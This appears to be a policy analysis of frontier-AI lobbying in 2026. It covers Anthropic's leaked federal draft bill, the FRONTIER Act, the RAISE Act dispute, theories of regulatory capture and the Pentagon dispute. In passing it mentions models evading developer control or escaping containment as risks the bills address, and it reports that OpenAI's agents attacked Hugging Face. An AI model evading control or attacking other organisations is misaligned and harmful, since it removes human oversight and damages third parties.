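The fairest comparison available between two labs is of the federal frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's framework for specifying preemption far more fully than the methods of measurement, the definitions of thresholds or the institutions that would assess the models. OpenAI's framework left most of that work to policymakers, while its override of state law was ready to use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preempting state law unless Congress enacted a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and said any preemption should be "surgical". On paper, Anthropic's was clearly the better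 offer. Four months later, a leak revealed what Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was by then the obvious comparison. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had negotiated over several months. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had long tried to find a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model's hacking abilities was what moved her. Anthropic had therefore already influenced the rival bill by disclosing what its model could do, without asking for anything.

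As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance, it would apply only to companies that invest heavily in AI research and development, and would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports.

Anthropic shared its own draft confidentially with a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on October 16. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would make outside evaluators assess the labs' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act sets requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft has no standards or licensing. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and would only need to register with the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that labs could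 pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors under such a system would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The ban on result-based fees does little to prevent this, because a lab that cannot pay more for a clean report can still hire a more lenient firm the next year, and every auditor would know that. Bullock objects to the draft's lack of licenses and standards, so his objection would not apply to a version that had them.

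The rules for stopping a dangerous model drew the most anger. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the order and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

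"Imminent" may be the hardest part to prove. An evaluation before release can show that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but can hardly show that anyone is about to try. A court might accept that the risk becomes imminent on the day of release. Otherwise, Commerce might be unable to act until the model was already in use.

The court would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't also tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but the omission may matter less than it seems. Commerce would first have to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the judge would already be aware of that harm. Listing only the harms of blocking could still tip a close case toward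 the company.

Calvin argues more broadly that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk, and Hashim finds no similar provision in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replies that the draft leaves the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. The government used export controls earlier in 2026, when a federal directive led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. If both descriptions are right, the draft would mainly have prevented states from suspending models.

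Commerce would also have had no power to write new rules, such as standards for evaluators or a definition of a safe model. Once federal law had overridden the states, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". Anthropic can't easily dismiss this point, because its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027, and Congress seldom revises a technical statute within a year.

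The two bills were mostly alike on preemption. Both would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, including the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported, and both would leave child safety laws in place. The draft's critics therefore cannot object to preemption alone, since the bill they prefer would override the same laws. Their objection has to be that Anthropic offered to give up the states' powers in exchange for less than that bill would provide.

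Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It has good provisions on the security of AI companies, and it addresses models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. These subjects are important, and a later bill could borrow the clauses. But security duties are worth less when nobody oversees those who check compliance, which is why Hashim counts one step forward and two large steps back. He also thinks the draft could have forestalled stronger regulation, because incidents over the summer had made Congress more willing to act than it was when Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill.

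### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic's first response was to defend the draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill represented the company's public framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, was more conciliatory. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length and answers it point by point. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the result did not include everything the company hoped for. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards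 for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that leaves the states unconstrained.

Cimino defended the court process as a guard against abuse, and compared it to the way the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks the comparison fails for two reasons. The workplace safety statute lets officials get a temporary order without notifying the company, and workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would have the government take the model down first and argue in court afterward. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, but concludes that Anthropic put its business interests first.

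Cimino said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. California uses those figures to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. A threshold that works well for requiring plans and disclosures may be much too high as the minimum for stopping a release.

In his December post, Amodei also says he has observed that agencies with unlimited power to approve or block a product often become lax, because nothing forces them to follow a rigorous process, while agencies that must justify their decisions to a judge tend to be stricter. A rule that sounds weak may therefore work better than one that sounds strong. He gives no examples. Even if he is right, the argument supports judicial review in general and gives no reason to prefer Anthropic's sequence to Mowshowitz's, since an agency that blocks a model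 first and defends the order in court a few days later must also justify itself to a judge.

Amodei admits that the company should not have packaged the text to look like a finished bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He says he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill through Congress. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October, although one can want Congress to adopt a set of policies without caring much about a particular text. Amodei also maintains that Anthropic advocates the same things in every setting as it does in its published framework, but by his own account the confidential draft was broader on preemption than the framework. The discrepancy may well have been careless rather than deliberate, but nobody outside the company would have known about it without the leak.

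Neither bill was close to becoming law by December 2026. Anthropic's draft had no sponsor, and Amodei was unsure whether the company would write legislative language again or offer a looser framework for members' own bills. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues urged House leaders in September to act at once on AI legislation, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Safety organizations and parts of the industry had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to the same release. At the end of November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, still described American AI legislation as largely stalled. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the FRONTIER Act passes in the last weeks of this one,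 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Evidence in Anthropic's favor

The leaked draft is only part of a longer record, and Amodei objects that critics give it too much weight. The best evidence on his side is his opposition to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress wanted to add to President Trump's tax bill in 2025. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Amodei criticized the moratorium in the *New York Times* as shortsighted and overbroad on June 5, 2025, while Congress was still considering it. The Senate later removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

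OpenAI, Google and Meta all supported a moratorium that year. Anthropic publicly opposed it before the vote, which put it at odds with an administration it wanted to do business with. Amodei believes this sort of opposition is partly why some parts of the government have since been hostile to the company. A position is better evidence of a lab's preferences when taking it harms the lab's interests.

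In his October 2025 statement, Amodei explained that the moratorium would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative, and that Anthropic had always preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. The company's objection was therefore only to preemption with nothing in return. That is consistent with its offer a year later to accept preemption in exchange for something, and the dispute over the leaked draft is about whether what it asked for was enough.

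Amodei writes that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic was able to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also thinks it played a key role in Illinois, whose SB 315 he calls the strongest such law in the country. If this is accurate, it counts significantly in the company's favor, because a lab that merely wanted to look responsible could have stopped after California. The evidence is weaker than for the moratorium because Amodei does not describe what Anthropic asked for in any of these states, and a stronger bill can still be weaker than the one its sponsor first wanted. The amendments that the company's lobbyists requested in Massachusetts, for example, would be better evidence of its preferences than its support for a bill there.

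The state campaign is also in tension with the federal draft, because in the same year Anthropic was helping states go further than SB 53 and circulating a draft that would have overridden much of what they passed. A defender could reply that strong state laws give Congress a reason to act and raise the standard a federal law must beat. That strategy is reasonable, but it works only if the company then holds out for a federal law stronger than the state ones.

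### Amodei's proposals for pacing

By late November, Anthropic's stated position was considerably stricter than its draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Independent testing and auditing would be mandatory.
3. Evaluators would work inside the labs, with access similar to an employee's.
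4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.
5. The government would be able to slow the frontier when safety required it, including by delaying or blocking a model.

The speed limit, the newest idea, would require a lab that had trained a much stronger model to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), which shows that such a delay is workable. But that is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require, presumably because a company that waited three months when its competitors did not would fall behind. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

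These proposals fix some of the draft's faults. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, which reverses the part of the draft that Anthropic had promised to revise. Evaluators with an employee's access would also be less likely to miss a problem than outsiders who visit periodically. The change on blocking models is less clear. Amodei now wants regulators to be able to hold back a dangerous model, but his December defense of the courts suggests that he would still require them to ask a judge first.

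It is hard to know how much of this reflects conviction, because the company would have published roughly this essay whether it had changed its mind or was responding to the election results. Amodei had called for slower development in September, before the leak, and he says his policy team was still turning those ideas into proposals while the draft circulated. This makes it less likely that he invented the whole program to quiet his critics. But the promise of a federal floor came after two weeks of public anger in October and an election that gave Congress to the party more inclined to regulate.

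Most of the five elements would also bind every frontier lab at once. They therefore fit the thesis that a lab that depends on investors will accept rules that slow everyone, but they cannot show whether Anthropic would accept a rule that made it lose its lead.

### The dispute over the RAISE Act

The most serious allegations about Anthropic's private lobbying come from Mikhail Samin, who argues that the company should be treated as an ordinary competitor in the AI race. One of them, about New York's RAISE Act, can be checked against the public record.

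In June 2025, after both chambers of the New York legislature had passed the bill, Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, listed the company's concerns on social media. He wrote that key definitions were too broad and that the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents was so short that labs would over-report. He also objected that the state might enforce the law without first giving a company a chance to correct a deficiency, and that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations posed "a real risk to smaller companies".

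Samin calls that last statement a lie, because the bill applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Bores, the bill's sponsor, called it misleading. He replied that financial firms already report hacking incidents within 72 hours, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He thought a right to fix problems before enforcement would leave the law with almost no force.

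Samin and Bores seem to be right about the threshold. A company that spends $100 million on computing for one model might be smaller than Google, but few readers would have understood "smaller companies" that way. No public evidence settles whether Clark knew the claim was misleading. His other objections were ordinary disagreements about drafting. The complaint about 72 hours looks weaker now because Anthropic's own draft later used the same period, although that deadline applied to evaluators who had finished an assessment, not to a lab in the middle of an incident.

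Anthropic said at the time that it gives feedback on many bills and would keep working with the states in the absence of a federal law. Clark thought state proposals should stick to transparency, and that ideally the whole country would have a single rule. The company later counted itself among RAISE's supporters. In December, Amodei described Anthropic's legislative history in California, Illinois and five other states but didn't mention New York. His general reply to safety advocates is that they often misread the politics, and that Anthropic was seeking the strongest bill that could pass. That explanation works less well for RAISE than for SB 1047, because the New York legislature had already passed RAISE when Clark spoke.

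Samin makes two further claims that outsiders cannot easily check. He says Anthropic's representatives privately told European officials that governments should not require frontier safety policies, the published rules that tie a model's capabilities to safeguards. He attributes this to policymakers and nonprofit staff whom he does not name. He also says Clark urged Obernolte in December 2024 to preempt state AI laws, which he presents as previously unreported. The claim about Obernolte is fairly plausible, since Clark and Amodei both said in public the next year that they preferred one national rule. The European claim would matter more if true, because it would put Anthropic's private position close to that of the labs it contrasts itself with. Without documents or a named witness, the European claim belongs in the record as an allegation.

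### How such a record can mislead

The most common mistake is to treat late endorsements like early ones. Meta praised SB 53 only after the legislature had passed it, when its approval could no longer change the text. Anthropic's support for the RAISE Act looks much the same in a table as its support for SB 53, but it came after public criticism and before the governor had decided. Support between passage and signature can still help, because a governor may be looking for a reason to sign or veto, but support after the signature mostly helps the company. The record should therefore list the date of each statement beside the last date on which anyone could have changed the outcome.

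Trade groups create the opposite difficulty, since they let a company oppose a bill without appearing to. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the AI Alliance and Tech:NYC all opposed the RAISE Act. Meta belongs to all three and Google to two. Recording Google as an opponent on that basis would be wrong, but so would leaving its cell blank. A company can publicly disagree with its trade group, so if it doesn't, the group's position is probably partly its own.

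A company gives up nothing by supporting a bill that is sure to fail. It may even benefit, because a lab that endorses a strict federal law in a deadlocked Congress can then ask the states to wait for it. Anthropic did better in 2025, when Amodei said that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress and backed SB 53 in the meantime. His five principles are harder to judge, because he published them on November 30, 2026, in the last weeks of a Congress that had shown little sign of acting on them. They will be stronger evidence if Anthropic still supports all five in 2027, when a committee might put them into a bill that could pass and the company's lobbyists would then have to say which wording they can accept.

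## Telling help with good rules from regulatory capture

A dated record shows what a lab asked for, but not why. Anthropic might support a testing law because it thinks untested models are dangerous, because the law would burden its rivals more than itself, or for both reasons. The sponsor's motives don't change whether a rule is good, but people usually have to judge a rule before they have seen it work. If they know what the sponsor stands to gain, they know which clauses to check more carefully.

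### How a rule can serve the companies it regulates

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the rules mainly benefit the industry, contrary to the common assumption that they exist to protect the public. A government can do things for a company that the company can't do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out of a market. Each established company gains a lot from such a rule, while each customer loses only a little, so the companies organize to get it and the customers mostly don't notice.

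In AI, the simplest route to this outcome is the cost of compliance. Suppose complying with a law costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that brings in $10 million. The large lab could support the law sincerely, and the law could still drive some of its competitors out of the market.

A weak rule can serve an incumbent too, if it displaces a stricter one, and the company that lobbied for it will look cooperative.

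Officials' dependence on company expertise is harder to see. Officials who cannot test a model have to ask its developer which tests are possible, and they are unlikely to require more than the developer describes. The danger is that they never learn enough to disagree with the developer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites the testing agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and concludes that companies had persuaded the government to let industry expertise lead. That conclusion seems too quick, because the agreements also gave officials access to models they would otherwise have known mainly through the companies' own reports.

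Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. Under this definition, a lab that persuades a legislature to pass a good law has not engaged in capture, and neither has an industry that benefits from a bad law it did not influence.

Most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI debates mean Stigler's version, in which incumbents back strict rules to block new entrants. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared the reverse, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three brought up market competition. One of them, an economist, thought barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought labs had no reason yet to seek protection from competitors, because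 they had not turned their technology into successful products. That no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, which by September 2026 had had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why people with selfish motives and people with public-spirited ones so often support the same law. Parts of the American South, for example, banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had the money to keep it in place.

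The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the bootleggers and Baptists comparison to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong. The effect of a Sunday ban on drunkenness depended on how people drank, and the bootleggers' profits were no evidence either way. Similarly, Anthropic could gain from a testing law that also prevents a disaster.

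Baptists and bootleggers both want the ban, but the Baptists want the sheriff to arrest bootleggers, while the bootleggers would cut his budget. Who checks compliance with a bill, and what happens to a company that fails, are therefore better evidence of whether a lab is acting as a bootlegger than the bill's stated purpose. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weak on enforcement because it required outside evaluators but set no standards for them. Anthropic also doesn't fit Yandle's story neatly, since it both gives the moral warning and has the commercial interest.

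A company can even want a rule that binds it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a formal model with a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. When the regulator set suitable safety standards for both the creator and the specialists, the standards worked as a commitment that neither could make alone, and both safety and performance were higher than without regulation. Weak standards for the specialists alone could backfire. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives a reason to be suspicious when a developer asks for weak rules that apply only to the specialists. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies building general-purpose models could escape requirements, leaving the duties to the businesses that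 deploy them.

### What studies of industry influence have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in January and February 2024. The experts worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working at a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy, invited additions, and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

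| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners and briefings with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that influence research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding data, or releasing only the flattering part | 9 |
| Status | Deference to famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
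| Media capture | Sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |

The top entry directly concerns Anthropic. Some experts worried that voluntary policies such as its Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation, because legislators who want to act can use them as a ready-made template. A former congressional staffer added that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to disputing a military plan with generals who produce all the statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing".

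Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. They also disagreed about what the public interest requires. They named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Whether someone diagnoses capture will therefore depend partly on their politics.

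The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of mechanisms probably prompted some of their answers. The ranking is also out of date. Interviewees named donations as important in only four interviews, but two years later the AI industry and its backers were spending heavily on elections.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted reports of 27 mechanisms of influence in 100 news articles. They drew the list of mechanisms from earlier research and their weekly discussions. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection shared among researchers. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article independently and then settled their differences.

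They found 249 instances, in all but 11 of the articles. Many involved attempts to influence public debate. Companies also often ignored existing laws or interpreted them in contentious ways. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

These counts could easily have come out differently. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had no mechanism in common. The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in 3% of the Reuters sample. That difference reflects who picked the articles rather than how much companies lobby.

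A sample of news contains only what reporters found out and editors thought worth printing. It will include many stories about a copyright lawsuit but none about a quiet meeting in which an aide agrees to drop a clause. The articles also cannot show whether any rule changed as a result. The list counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture whatever its aim, so a lab that lobbied for a stricter law would presumably add to the count. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes, but they still conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. That could be true, but the 249 instances are weak evidence for it.

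Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine the safety techniques themselves. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law. A company might avoid privacy law by training on synthetic data, which arguably describes no real person. It might change future law by promoting its own safety evaluations as the answer.

Yew and Judge argue that evaluations are part of a loop that delays binding rules. Companies present their tests as rigorous, which suggests that a voluntary promise to add safeguards at a certain level of capability is enough protection. They also say that the science of testing is young, which suggests that it is too early for binding rules. More research follows, which makes the voluntary approach look more scientific, and binding rules are postponed again. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to California's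 SB 1047, in which he called the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its Responsible Scaling Policy would not alter current uses of Claude.

The two claims about testing are compatible, because a test can be good enough to justify caution and still too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge do not say that the techniques fail to protect people, and their evidence is mostly what companies have written, so it can't show that any law was weakened. But the argument suggests watching whether companies keep calling the science too immature, as they would if its immaturity were a pretext. Anthropic's record since then is mixed. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory testing, but the draft bill the company circulated didn't specify how good the testers had to be.

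### Questions to ask about a rule and its sponsor

A useful first test is whether the rule binds the lab that wants it. California's SB 53 passes narrowly, since it binds Anthropic but, by Anthropic's account, formalized things the company already did. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies may want this kind of law because it spares them new compliance spending and makes their competitors catch up. That is a selfish reason to support a law, but the public still gains something, because competitors have to adopt the practices and Anthropic can no longer quietly drop them.

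The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, made a request that looks more like regulatory capture. Yew and Judge report that it asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Meta was then releasing its main models under that label, so it stood to escape many of the duties its competitors would have had to meet. There are also sincere arguments for protecting open models, because outside researchers can study and adapt them.

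Another question is whether the rule exempts small firms. In October 2025 David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and of damaging startups. Amodei replied within days that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to the exemption for smaller companies that Anthropic had proposed for SB 53. This is a good answer to the charge of capture in Stigler's sense, since a company trying to crush startups would not usually ask legislators to exempt them. But it does not address the worry that Anthropic prefers mild rules for itself, and it barely addresses the effect on a rival just above the threshold.

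Exemptions for smaller firms can be a form of capture. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues brought up Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Mistral was far smaller than Google, but it was building general-purpose models, whose risks don't depend on the developer's revenue.

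A harder test is whether the lab would still back a rule that benefited its rivals. Sacks raised a version of this in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Nothing prevents Anthropic from pausing alone. The reply is that a lone pause mostly gives the lead to someone else, and that the law can make it hard for competitors to agree on a joint one. This is convincing for a long slowdown but less so for a short one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed wait after training a much stronger model, which presumably benefits its rivals, but it wants the longer wait only if everybody has to observe it.

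Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan, which includes the longer wait, "regulatory capture". Whether the waiting rule fits that description depends on how a bill would define a "much stronger" model. If it means much stronger than anything else in the field, the leader would wait most often and the others could catch up. If it means much stronger than the same lab's previous model, all labs would wait equally and the leader would keep its lead. Anthropic's choice between those definitions would be better evidence of its motives than anything Amodei has said about them.

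Others share Sacks' suspicion. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes in the conservative *National Review* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah wants regulation that the labs don't design, whereas Sacks' charge mostly serves as an argument for less regulation.

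Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who accuse others of capture when it suits their own interests, and cite research finding that talk of capture helped legitimize the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Sacks is a technology investor. This doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's views because of his financial interests should discount Sacks' views too.

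### The Pentagon dispute

The last test is whether a lab has suffered for its position. The clearest case is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated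 what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

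More than a hundred business customers immediately contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stayed in place.

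The courts have split. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In a separate case about a designation under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not written for suppliers that openly enforce limits on their products. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's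 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Defenders of the Pentagon think Anthropic is trying to overrule an elected government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that Anthropic may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. This view has some support in the testimony of Under Secretary Emil Michael, who declared that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Other parts of the record count against it. The limits existed only in the contract, Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

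The episode is about as good a test of Anthropic's sincerity as outsiders are likely to get. Hegseth had stated the penalty before Amodei refused, so the company knew what it was risking. Its rivals also stood to gain. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The figure of several billion dollars should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic estimated it in a lawsuit where a larger harm helped its case, and because the March injunction prevented much of the loss. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed.

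But Anthropic took this loss in a dispute over how a customer may use its models, while people who worry about capture usually worry about how governments may oversee Anthropic. A company can sincerely refuse to help with mass surveillance and still lobby for lenient audits of its own work. So the dispute should make an observer more confident that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for a principle, but only slightly more confident that they will accept strict supervision.

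On one reading, Anthropic became wary of giving officials any broad power over AI models after the government tried to punish it with a national security designation. This would explain why the draft bill required the Commerce Department to go to court before blocking a model, and told the judge to decide "without deference" to the department. In April, the Washington appeals court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, partly out of deference to the military's judgment.

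The reading is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Amodei was already arguing against prescriptive law in 2024, and Jack Clark complained about enforcement under New York's RAISE Act in 2025. Fear of political retaliation also explains the court process much better than it explains the lack of standards for evaluators, although a hostile administration could perhaps license only evaluators it liked. Where the fear applies, it is self-interested but reasonable. A president who can block a model for safety reasons can also block one because its maker has criticized him, and the public has a stake in preventing that.

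### What investors will allow

Leicht explains how investors could narrow the range of rules a lab can support. They can always put their money into a less cautious lab, so a company that seemed willing to let safety rules keep an expensive model off the market would struggle to fund the next one. This pressure can influence the policy team's positions even if nobody on the team is cynical, because its members own shares, want to keep their influence inside the company, and learn which proposals executives will approve.

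Anthropic's 2026 securities filing warns that the rules it supports could slow its growth, which is some evidence against this argument. If investors tolerated no costly advocacy, a company about to sell them shares would have had a strong reason to leave that warning out. The warning also gives Anthropic some room to support costly rules, because people who buy shares after reading it will find it harder to complain. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against shareholders' returns.

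But the warning commits the company to nothing. It doesn't name any rule that Anthropic would accept at the expense of its lead, and rules the company already follows could fit the wording. The rest of the sales pitch creates pressure against rules that would slow the company. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing its listing. Investors who buy at a price based on a market that large lose money if a law delays the company in reaching it.

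The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the strongest version of Leicht's argument, since Anthropic did not give in even though investors were worried. But that was in February 2026, before any public listing, when Amodei had to reassure a fairly small group of backers who knew the company well. Shareholders who bought at a valuation that assumes very fast growth may be less patient, particularly if the next costly position is support for a law that lets a competitor catch up.

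## Judging how much of a rule is the lab's doing

A lab can campaign for a good rule and see it pass without having changed anything, if the rule would have passed anyway. The difference the lab makes is the probability that the rule is in force on a given date with the lab's action, minus the probability without it. If a bill had a 60% chance of passing with Anthropic's support and a 55% chance without it, Anthropic made a difference of five percentage points, whether or not the bill passed. The difference is negative if the lab's action made the rule less likely.

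An estimate of a lab's influence depends on what its action is compared with. A lukewarm letter can look helpful compared with silence but harmful compared with a warm letter. The action being judged can be as small as one endorsement or as large as everything the company has done since its founding. A lab may have little effect on whether a bill passes but a large effect on what it requires, so it is better to estimate the two effects separately. The estimate also depends on the date, because a lab that brings a rule forward by a year makes a large difference in that year and perhaps none afterward.

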